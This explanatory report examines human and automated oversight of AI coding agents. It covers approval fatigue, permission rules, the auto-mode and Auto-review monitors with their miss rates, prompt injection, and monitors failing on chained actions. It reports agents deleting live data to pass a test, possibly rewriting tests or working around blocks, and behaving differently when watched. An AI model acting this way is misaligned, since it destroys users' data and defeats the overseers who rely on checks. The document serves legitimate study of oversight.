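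| Actions reviewed | Average catch rate | Chance that a random selection includes the harmful action | How often the sorting must include it to beat reviewing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 25% | 56% |
| 30 | 99% | 30% | 56% |
| 50 | 87% | 50% | 64% |
| 100 | 56% | 100% | – |

The advantage is much smaller with a more realistic reviewer. Suppose the engineer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewing all 100 actions then catches the harmful one 11% of the time, and reviewing only the 30 riskiest catches it about 14% of the time. Fewer prompts still work better, but the engineer usually misses the harmful action either way. To do much better, the engineer has to use the time saved to check each remaining action more closely. In an hour, the engineer has 36 seconds per action to review 100 but two minutes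 per action to review 30, which is enough to open the file or check whether a table is live.

### People disagree about what is risky

Someone has to decide what counts as risky before picking out the riskiest 30 actions. Turan measured how much three reviewers agreed on whether each of the 125 actions was safe, needed approval or should be blocked. Their kappa score was 0.52, usually considered moderate, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement that chance would produce. One reviewer called 87 actions safe, while another called only 45 safe.

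These reviewers were AI personas that Turan created by instructing a language model to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The differing instructions built in some disagreement, so the figure is not an estimate of how much human engineers would agree.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides better evidence that people disagree about which actions to allow. 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. For four of the seven, including reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet, 12 people allowed the action and 22 refused it. Two people picked at random from that group would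 have disagreed about such an action 47% of the time.

Some actions counted as missed in such a study are therefore ones the user was happy with. For example, 30 of the 34 users let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

People agree much more about what an action does. When Yan had three people label 120 software tools by the kind of action each performs, the data it handles and whether it affects anyone else, their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on comparable scales. A company can therefore base its sorting rules on facts, such as whether an action deletes live data or sends something outside the company. One person who is accountable for the losses can decide which of those facts require a review, so that the decision doesn't depend on which engineer is on duty.

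### "Ask" postpones the decision

Writing rules in advance does not help much if they leave the decision for later. Another 35 participants in Yan's study set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that exceeded the user's request, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. As a result, they blocked only about 40% of such actions overall, compared with 60% in the other group, even though they answered fewer prompts. Participants still reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement.

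Yan could not determine why the rule-writers approved so much. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts, but that can't fully explain it. For the purchase of a $25 airport lounge pass, 31 of the 35 rule-writers saw a prompt and 19 approved it. If the other four had also seen a prompt and refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who reviewed every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel already protected, but the study did not test this.

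For private data, "never" would have been a better rule than "ask". None of the tasks required the assistant to read private data, so "never" would have blocked every unwanted action in that category without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask", which was understandable because they didn't know what requests would come. An engineer who knows that the library replacement doesn't require customers' addresses should change that row of the table from "ask" to "forbid" and withhold access.

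### When every action should wait

The reason to send fewer prompts is to reduce fatigue, so it doesn't apply when there are few prompts to begin with. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives 20 actions a day reviews them all equally well. Sorting the actions can then only do harm, by holding back from review one that the reviewer would have caught.

The human evidence is consistent with this. A third group in Yan's study saw prompts for only 10 of the 18 actions, because a model had automatically allowed eight harmless ones. The 10 included all seven actions that exceeded the user's request, and the group blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% for people who reviewed all 18 actions. Removing nearly half of the prompts did not visibly improve attention, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

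The case for asking every time is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a mistaken command could destroy the shop's database and its backups, at a cost of $1 million. Even if the engineer catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, a $2 review pays for itself when the chance of harm is above 1 in 68,000. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely for an agent that may devise a new procedure on every run, so nobody can soundly exempt some of these commands as safe enough. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though auto mode outperformed people in its study.

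However, a quick prompt is a poor use of the reviewer's time for such actions. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100, and a $2 review with a 13.6% catch rate prevents $13.60 of it. Suppose that spending half an hour reading the command, checking what it will affect and restoring a backup as a test raises the catch rate to 80%. This longer review costs $30 and prevents $80 of the expected loss. When only a few such actions come up each week, the company can review all of them this way.

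The number of approval requests tends to grow, though. A team may start with five changes to the live shop each week and reach fifty a day after adding agents, with the same engineer still approving every one. The company should therefore decide in advance how many requests one reviewer can get before it starts sorting them or adds another reviewer.

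## What close supervision costs in speed and quality

Close supervision has more drawbacks than the couple of minutes an engineer spends on each review. The agent sits idle until the engineer answers, and the engineer has to drop other work to do so. Users who tire of the approval prompts switch them off. An agent that is refused permission may choose a worse way to reach the same goal, and a person can spoil good work by correcting it. Sending fewer prompts reduces the waiting, the interruptions and the temptation to switch the checks off, but it helps less with bad refusals and corrections, because a single one can ruin a run.

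### Waiting and interruptions

Suppose the maintenance agent has eight hours of work to do, and each approval prompt stops it for three minutes on average. If it stops 100 times, it waits for five hours in total and finishes after 13 hours. Cutting the stops to 30 reduces the wait to 1.5 hours, and the agent finishes after 9.5 hours.

Reading may take up only a small part of each stop. An engineer who spends one hour reading 100 prompts gives each one 36 seconds, so the other two minutes and 24 seconds of a three-minute stop are spent noticing the prompt and getting to it. If the engineer instead spends that hour on the 30 riskiest actions, each gets two minutes of reading. Each stop then lasts nearly four and a half minutes, but the agent finishes after about 10 hours and 12 minutes, almost three hours sooner than with a quick look at all 100.

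Some waits are also much longer than the average. A prompt that arrives at the start of a one-hour lunch break delays the agent as long as 20 ordinary stops. The agent can use some of that time if it has work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it cannot test a package it has no permission to install. If it carries on as though the answer will be yes, it will have more work to redo if the answer is no.

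An engineer who gets 100 prompts in 13 hours has to answer one about every eight minutes, compared with one every 19 minutes for 30 prompts in 9.5 hours. Between prompts the engineer is presumably doing other work, and has to find their place in it again after each answer. The three-minute figure doesn't include that time, because the agent is already running again by then.

Some interruptions are unnecessary. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. There is only one such draft, yet the agent asks which one the user means. The models in the study asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. The study used a small artificial workspace and a rule-based program in place of a human supervisor, so that range may not hold for agents in ordinary use.

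Agents can also fail to ask when they should. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a set of tests on professional desktop software, two models rarely asked for missing information and had their lowest success rates on the tasks where they needed to ask. An engineer can't assume that an agent will ask for the information it needs just because it asks many questions.

### Users who switch the checks off

According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The 62% includes anyone who did so even once, perhaps in a sandbox where little could go wrong. The 25% is better evidence of habit, although it doesn't show how many of those sessions had access to anything valuable.

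A strict review policy catches fewer harmful actions if engineers sometimes bypass it. In the earlier example of a reviewer who tires, an engineer who reviewed all 100 actions caught the harmful one 56% of the time. If engineers switched the prompts off on a quarter of days, that would fall to 42%. Reviewing only the 30 riskiest actions caught it 79% of the time, and would still catch it 59% of the time with the same amount of bypassing. Engineers would probably also bypass the prompts less often if they had 70 fewer a day. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated review because prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks altogether.

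Anthropic also claims that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of automated review ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for others to review and merge). The size of the gain is believable. If an agent stops 40 times for three minutes each during eight hours of work, the job takes ten hours, so removing the stops lets it do 25% more in the same time.

But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and these users chose automated review themselves. Developers who give agents long tasks have the most to gain from fewer prompts, and they may ship more changes whatever their settings. Teams with thorough automated tests may feel safer letting an agent run, and the same tests help them merge code quickly. Either group would make automated review look productive even if it had no effect. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how large or useful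 the changes were, or how many the team later reversed.

A trial that assigned the setting at random would solve the self-selection problem. Anthropic's rollout could serve as a rougher test. On August 14, 2026, the company made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A researcher could compare how each group's output changed after that date. To avoid self-selection, the individual and Team group would have to include everyone whose default changed, even those who switched back. The result would still be less reliable than a randomised trial because the two groups differ in other ways.

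### What research on supervised people does and doesn't show

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether close control makes people work less well. In their experimental game, one player acted as an employer and another as a worker. The employer could set a minimum level of performance before the worker chose how much to do. Most workers did less when the employer set a minimum. When asked, most of those who had reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

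The employer's payoff did not consistently rise or fall with control. In an invented example, half the workers would freely give 30 units of effort and the other half nothing, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 raises the idle workers to 10, but if the willing ones take offence and drop to 15, the average falls to 12.5. A minimum of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20. A mild rule can therefore do worse than either no rule or a strict one. Later laboratory studies in several countries have produced conflicting results on whether the lost goodwill outweighs the benefits of control.

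Research in real workplaces is mostly about electronic monitoring, such as software that records how fast an employee types. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. Monitoring was associated with slightly better task performance (a correlation of 0.11) and more stress (0.19). When employers gave no purpose for the monitoring, performance was no better, but stress was still higher. The published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), covered 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

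Some field evidence, however, links closer supervision to better work. *The Invisible Eye?*, a pair of field studies, found that employees who were assessed more often handled calls better. Frequent assessment may help, or well-run teams may simply assess people more often.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on the mechanism. AI agents have no known counterpart to resentment or the feeling of being distrusted, though some models behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. An engineer has no good reason to relax checks on a maintenance agent in the hope of earning its goodwill. The findings on stress apply to the engineer instead, particularly if the company records how quickly each person answers prompts.

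Delay does carry over to AI agents, since any worker who has to wait for permission finishes later. So does working to the measure, which means satisfying what the supervisor checks at the expense of what the supervisor wants. The maintenance agent did this when it deleted a live table to make a test pass. This required only a goal that the agent could meet by passing the test, not a grudge. Running the same test more often would not have helped. The engineer needed to check something the agent was not trying to satisfy, such as whether the number of customer orders stayed the same after the repair.

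### When a correction makes the result worse

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the better the agent, the more correct work they can spoil. Suppose an agent gets 90 results in 100 right, and its reviewer fixes half of the wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the right ones. The reviewer fixes five results and spoils nine, which leaves 86 right. If the agent had got only 50 right, the same reviewer would have fixed 25 and spoiled five, leaving 70 right.

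Experiments on people working with AI show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 studies, mostly of older systems that did not generate text or images. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary). The combination did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

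The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 420 papers, with almost entirely new studies. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. If results follow a normal distribution, the average joint result beats only about 36% of the results the better party produces alone.

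The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI by itself, and those results varied widely. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

Both analyses average ordinary performance, such as speed, accuracy or creative quality, rather than measuring oversight itself, and an average can hide a rare disaster. A reviewer who makes a hundred results slightly worse but prevents the loss of a customer database may still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this analysis was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work was the cause. The finding would fit an arrangement in which the engineer decides whether the maintenance agent may touch the live database but doesn't rewrite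 code that works just to suit their own taste.

*Plan-Then-Execute* tests oversight more directly, because its participants supervised agents. When participants helped with planning, they sometimes made the plan worse. When they were involved while the agent carried out the plan, performance improved significantly in only one task, where the agent had picked the wrong travel itinerary and they could correct it.

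Even a justified correction can do damage if the agent handles it badly. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this with an automated critic in place of a person. When the critic predicted that a run would fail, it either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that failure was likely. The effect on the success rate is:

**change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d**

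Intervention by a critic helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r is the share of those runs that the critic rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail.

The critic was good at distinguishing failing runs from successful ones, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it still did harm on tasks where the agents often succeeded. On one set of questions, a model's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least damaging version. Two other models lost little or nothing on the same questions.

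On simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, the critic helped slightly. In a 50-task pilot with one model, 89% of runs failed without it. The critic turned about 12% of those failures into successes, but it also caused about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. At those rates, it helps only when more than 82% of runs would fail without it. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the pilot, and the best version of the critic achieved 4.7. Over the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain for this model was 2.8 points.

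A person might do better than this critic, whose warning did not say what was wrong. In *DeskCraft*, both models did best when the user gave concrete guidance on what to revise, and worse when an interruption forced them to change the plan midway. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests agents that browse the web, cites earlier work in which models' performance dropped severely when users interrupted their reasoning or changed the problem. Telling the maintenance agent "keep the old table and rename it" should therefore disturb it less than telling it "this looks wrong".

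A refusal gives the agent even less guidance. If the engineer refuses to let the agent delete the table, the agent may try to empty it instead, or rewrite the test so that it passes. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user when the company's automated monitor blocks an action, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around them.

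A bad correction can also affect later runs. According to *Human Interventions as Labels*, some developers train models on people's corrections as further demonstrations of what to do. If a correction is wrong, the model may learn the mistake.

### Catching a wrong turn early

Agents also repair many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. An overseer who steps in at the first sign of trouble will therefore often interrupt a repair.

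The other 678 errors are the reason to intervene. Among runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task 60% of the time if it corrected all of them, 18% if it corrected only some, and 20.6% if it corrected none. An overseer who dealt with the remaining errors might rescue some of the failed runs. But Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, and a hard task may both lead to errors the agent can't fix and cause it to fail for other reasons, so the gain would probably be smaller than those percentages suggest. Waiting to see whether the agent recovers is also safe only if the error is reversible. An overseer who waits two steps after the maintenance agent deletes the live table is too late to save the orders.

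An early check can save far more time than it takes. If the agent chooses the wrong approach in the first hour of an eight-hour run and the engineer looks only at the end, seven hours of work may be wasted. A ten-minute check after the first hour, with an 80% chance of catching the mistake, saves time on average if the agent makes this mistake in more than about 3% of runs. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with scheduled checks also suggests that early checks can save time.

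Some mistakes are visible in the plan before the agent starts. In one task in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the model's plan put two transactions into a single step. When participants could not edit the plan, the agent missed one of them. Someone reading the plan could have split the step.

The timing of a check also matters. A check scheduled for the one-hour mark might have come a minute after the maintenance agent deleted the table. An engineer who can pause the run only once would do better to pause it after a specific event, such as the first failed database test, than at a set time.

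## Using an automated monitor as the first reviewer

An engineer can check only some of what the maintenance agent does, but a program can check every action before it runs and call a person only when something seems wrong. Anthropic's auto mode works this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026, so many programmers now have a monitor as their first reviewer unless they change the setting.

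### From proposed action to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes the route that each action takes:

1. Safe actions go straight through. Reading a file changes nothing, and a programmer can easily reverse an edit inside the project, so neither waits for the monitor.
2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter is a language model that gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
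3. If the filter finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the slower check also finds the action dangerous, the software refuses it and sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

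Both checks use the same rules. Anthropic supplies a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending data to a service the user never named. A company can edit this list, add exceptions and specify which of its own systems to trust. The monitor also checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A request to replace a payment library doesn't authorise deleting a table, so the monitor should block the deletion. The agent might then rename the table instead or ask the engineer about it.

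If the monitor allows a harmful action, the last step does nothing about it, and the engineer finds out from the trace or from the damage the action causes.

### Why the monitor doesn't see the agent's explanations

The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they may contain a persuasive case for a bad action. Before deleting the orders table, for example, the maintenance agent might have wrongly described it as a leftover from an old test, and a reviewer with no way to check might have believed it.

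Anthropic also removes tool results from the monitor's input, because a file or web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

In Anthropic's tests, the monitor performed worse on a set of overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

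With the chosen design, the monitor may lack a fact it needs. If the maintenance agent had looked inside the table and found last week's orders, the monitor would have seen the query but not the orders.

### How often the monitor is wrong

A monitor can miss a harmful action, or it can raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic measured false alarms by running the monitor on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised. The table shows the results and what they would mean for the maintenance agent, which takes 100 outward actions a day, one of them harmful.

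| | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False blocks for the maintenance agent | About 8 a day | About 0.4 a day |
| Harmful actions missed for the maintenance agent | One every 15 days | One every 6 days |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the filter had rightly flagged.

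The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or one miss every three to eleven days. The false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, but it may understate false alarms on the maintenance agent's outward actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 10,000 actions were file reads and project edits, which never reach the monitor. If three-quarters were, as with the maintenance agent, the monitor wrongly blocked 1.6% of the actions it judged, which would mean 1.6 false blocks a day. That is still tolerable, because the agent usually only has to retry after a false block.

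One miss every six days is about 42 missed harmful actions in a 250-day working year. An engineer who reviews all 100 actions and catches 11% of the harmful ones, as in the earlier estimate, would miss more than 220. The monitor misses far fewer, but the company still needs backups and enforced limits.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users may be able to help by specifying what the agent is allowed to change, since a precise request is harder to misread as permission for something else.

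### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions for severity and authorisation. All of them had been flagged by its safety software and came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

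Like the comparison of pull requests, this one was not randomized. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves do their riskiest work under manual approval, which would produce a gap between the modes even if the monitor stopped nothing. But auto mode lets an agent run longer, so each auto-mode session may have had more opportunities for harm.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the software flagged all 24. If it flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions but 381 manual ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode, although harm was equally common in both. Anthropic gives no session counts, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation or calculate a margin of error.

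Using a model as the grader could also bias the results in the monitor's favour. If the grader treats vague requests as consent, as the monitor often does, it will count some actions the monitor wrongly allowed as things the user asked for. Anthropic doesn't report comparing the grades with human judgements. The result suggests that auto mode does no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

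### Outside tests

Anthropic also had outside companies test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the monitor missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, across this set and a further set that Anthropic had not seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, found that no planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand had succeeded against Claude models without the monitor, so the test could show little benefit from adding it. Later in August, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, shared an outside researcher's report that he had defeated the monitor, and agreed with him that unattended agents also need a sandbox.

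Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for software infrastructure work. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 never reached the monitor because auto mode's design exempts them from review. Among the 160 actions the monitor reviewed, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

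Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different kind of work. Their result fits Anthropic's account of the misses, because a monitor is most likely to misjudge consent when a request is ambiguous. A company whose engineers give agents vague instructions should therefore expect more misses than Anthropic found.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found a modest benefit from auto mode on 682 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request carelessly would do harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval step, but fewer tasks were completed safely (44.0% compared with 57.4%). These figures are a poor guide to how the commercial product performs, because neither the agent nor the reviewing model came from Anthropic, each task ran only once, and different software ran the agent in the two conditions.

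Wu and colleagues argue that monitors miss harm mainly because they judge a command by its text, without seeing its effects, as a person does when asked whether to run a setup script. They built a monitor that runs the command in a sandbox with no network access, lists what changed, and then keeps the result or restores the previous state. When they replaced the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode with this monitor, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

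In one test by Wu and colleagues, a command to update a database also removed three tables. Their monitor detected that the database had shrunk by more than a third and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. A similar trial run on a copy of the shop's database would have exposed the deletion of the orders table. But a trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email. Wu and colleagues were also testing their own invention, so other researchers need to repeat the result.

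### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had a similar mode since April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a second agent, the reviewer, decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

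In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which came from actions Claude had actually attempted. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability. It is a weak measure of safety, because users who approve by habit also approve harmful requests. If every refusal in that test was a false alarm, the maintenance agent would face about 0.9 false blocks a day.

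The two companies let the reviewer see different things. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning, according to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check whether the orders table was live. But because it reads the agent's messages, a misleading explanation could influence it. OpenAI's software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

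### Judging one action or a whole sequence

Auto mode and Auto-review both decide on one action at a time, although each reviewer has some record of the earlier steps. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. For example, the maintenance agent might move last year's orders into an archive table to speed up a test, then delete the archive two hours later because no program uses it. The first action loses no data and the second looks like routine cleanup, but together they erase a year of orders.

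*PASTABench* (2026), a set of tests for agent monitors, points out that most monitors assess each decision on its own, which makes this kind of harm difficult to detect. An audit would come too late to prevent it. The alternative is for the monitor to follow the sequence of decisions while the agent works.

OpenAI built an automated monitor in 2026 after pausing an internal model that worked for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.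 OpenAI published no miss rate or false alarm rate, and acknowledged that the first version interrupted people more often than necessary.

A monitor has to read much more to follow a sequence of actions than to check each action on its own. If it rereads the whole record after each of the maintenance agent's 400 daily actions, it reads 80,200 entries (1 + 2 + … + 400), compared with 400 if it reads each action once. Reviewing the record after every 20 actions cuts this to 4,200 entries, but the agent may take 19 more actions before the monitor notices a problem. A company could check each outward action before it runs and also review the whole record after every 20 actions.

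A longer record may also worsen the monitor's judgement, as Anthropic found when it added the agent's messages and tool results. OpenAI's experience suggests the extra context can help on long runs, but neither company has published a test of both approaches on the same cases.

### The dispute over replacing human approval

Supporters of automated approval argue that a monitor does not get tired, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands seemed to. They also compare the monitor with how people actually behave, since people often approve prompts without reading them or turn them off.

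Willison accepts that a monitor is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that Anthropic's monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that study, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. His main objection, which he raised when auto mode launched in March 2026, is that an AI reviewer may be inconsistent. He has more confidence in a sandbox that restricts files and network access by fixed rules. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review guarantees nothing, and its testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled. These weaknesses are a good argument for enforced limits but a weak one for approval prompts, since people are inconsistent too.

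Another objection is that the monitor may share blind spots with the agent, because both are language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors. Models from the same company also agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on that set, so buying the monitor from a different company may help less than expected. The effect may be larger or smaller for approval decisions than for these exam questions.

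Models may also judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models the same risky action either as a step in their own conversation or as something a user submitted in a new one. The models reported it less often when it appeared to be their own. Just telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect. A company can therefore reduce the problem by reviewing actions in a separate conversation, even with the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a separate reviewer, but this doesn't help if the agent and the monitor both mistake a live database table for a leftover one.

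Critics also object that a monitor cannot be held responsible. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules for high-risk AI expect people to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions, and they recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, for properties that require no judgement. Deciding whether a vague request covers a deletion does require judgement, so auto mode goes beyond what they recommend. Supporters can reply that a person who clicks "approve" without reading isn't really making the final decision. That is true, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the monitor's mistakes. A company that relies on a monitor should name a person who is accountable for the monitor's rules and for what it misses.

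The last objection is that people will stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents. A monitor could make the problem worse, because the engineer would have almost nothing to do until something serious happened and would be out of practice by then. Supporters can answer that approval prompts don't keep people alert either. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues report testing whether people intervene better after weeks with a monitor or after weeks of prompts, so this question remains open.

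### Which actions should still go to a person

Anthropic considers Claude Code's auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch the checks off. For people who review every action carefully, it thinks replacing that review with the monitor is arguably a step backwards, and calls the monitor "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended running auto mode in isolated environments.

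For routine changes to live records, the monitor may be enough. In the earlier example, each change carried an expected loss of $20. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful changes, an expected loss of $3.40 remains. A $2 review that catches 80% of the harmful changes the monitor missed saves $2.72, only 72 cents more than it costs. A hurried review that catches 13.6% of them saves 46 cents.

The engineer could instead review the actions on which the two automated checks disagree. Anthropic doesn't describe this arrangement, but its figures imply about eight such actions a day for the maintenance agent, so a one-hour review would allow more than seven minutes for each. If the engineer caught 80% of the harmful ones, the overall catch rate would rise from 83% to about 91%. But only about one in 78 would be harmful, so the engineer might soon start approving them out of habit. If the engineer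 caught only 5% of the harmful ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught commands that the monitor had allowed, the overall catch rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

High-stakes actions are different because the value of a careful review depends heavily on the monitor's miss rate. The half-hour review costs $30 and catches 80% of harmful commands. For the command with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million loss, that review is worth its cost if the monitor misses more than 37.5% of harmful commands. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is well below that threshold, but the 70% that Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous infrastructure work is well above it. Until the company has measured the monitor's miss rate on its own infrastructure commands, the engineer should keep reviewing the most dangerous ones.

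## Keeping the overseer informed without stopping the work

When a monitor reviews most of the maintenance agent's actions, the engineer answers few prompts and sees little of the work. The engineer still needs to know whether the agent is keeping to the plan, using a sound method and leaving the shop's data intact. Most of this information is in the trace, but few people have time to read it.

### The record is too long to read

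Passi and Singh use one experiment to show how much an overseer would have to read. Five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, while trying to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents belonged to Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and the others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The log comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study of how developers find faults in such systems.

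The system's answer was wrong (the cities are Braintree and Honolulu), and so was its answer to a baseball question, which took 71 messages and 6,368 words. Epperson and colleagues gave six people with experience of language models 15 minutes per log to work out what had gone wrong. Reading the log about the cities in full would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. An ordinary overseer doesn't know whether there is an error to look for, but the participants knew the correct answer from the start. They still read for about ten minutes on average before they tried a fix.

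On the baseball question, the web-browsing agent misread a table of statistics, partly because the planning agent hadn't told it to sort the table first. Someone who knew to check that step could have skipped most of the log.

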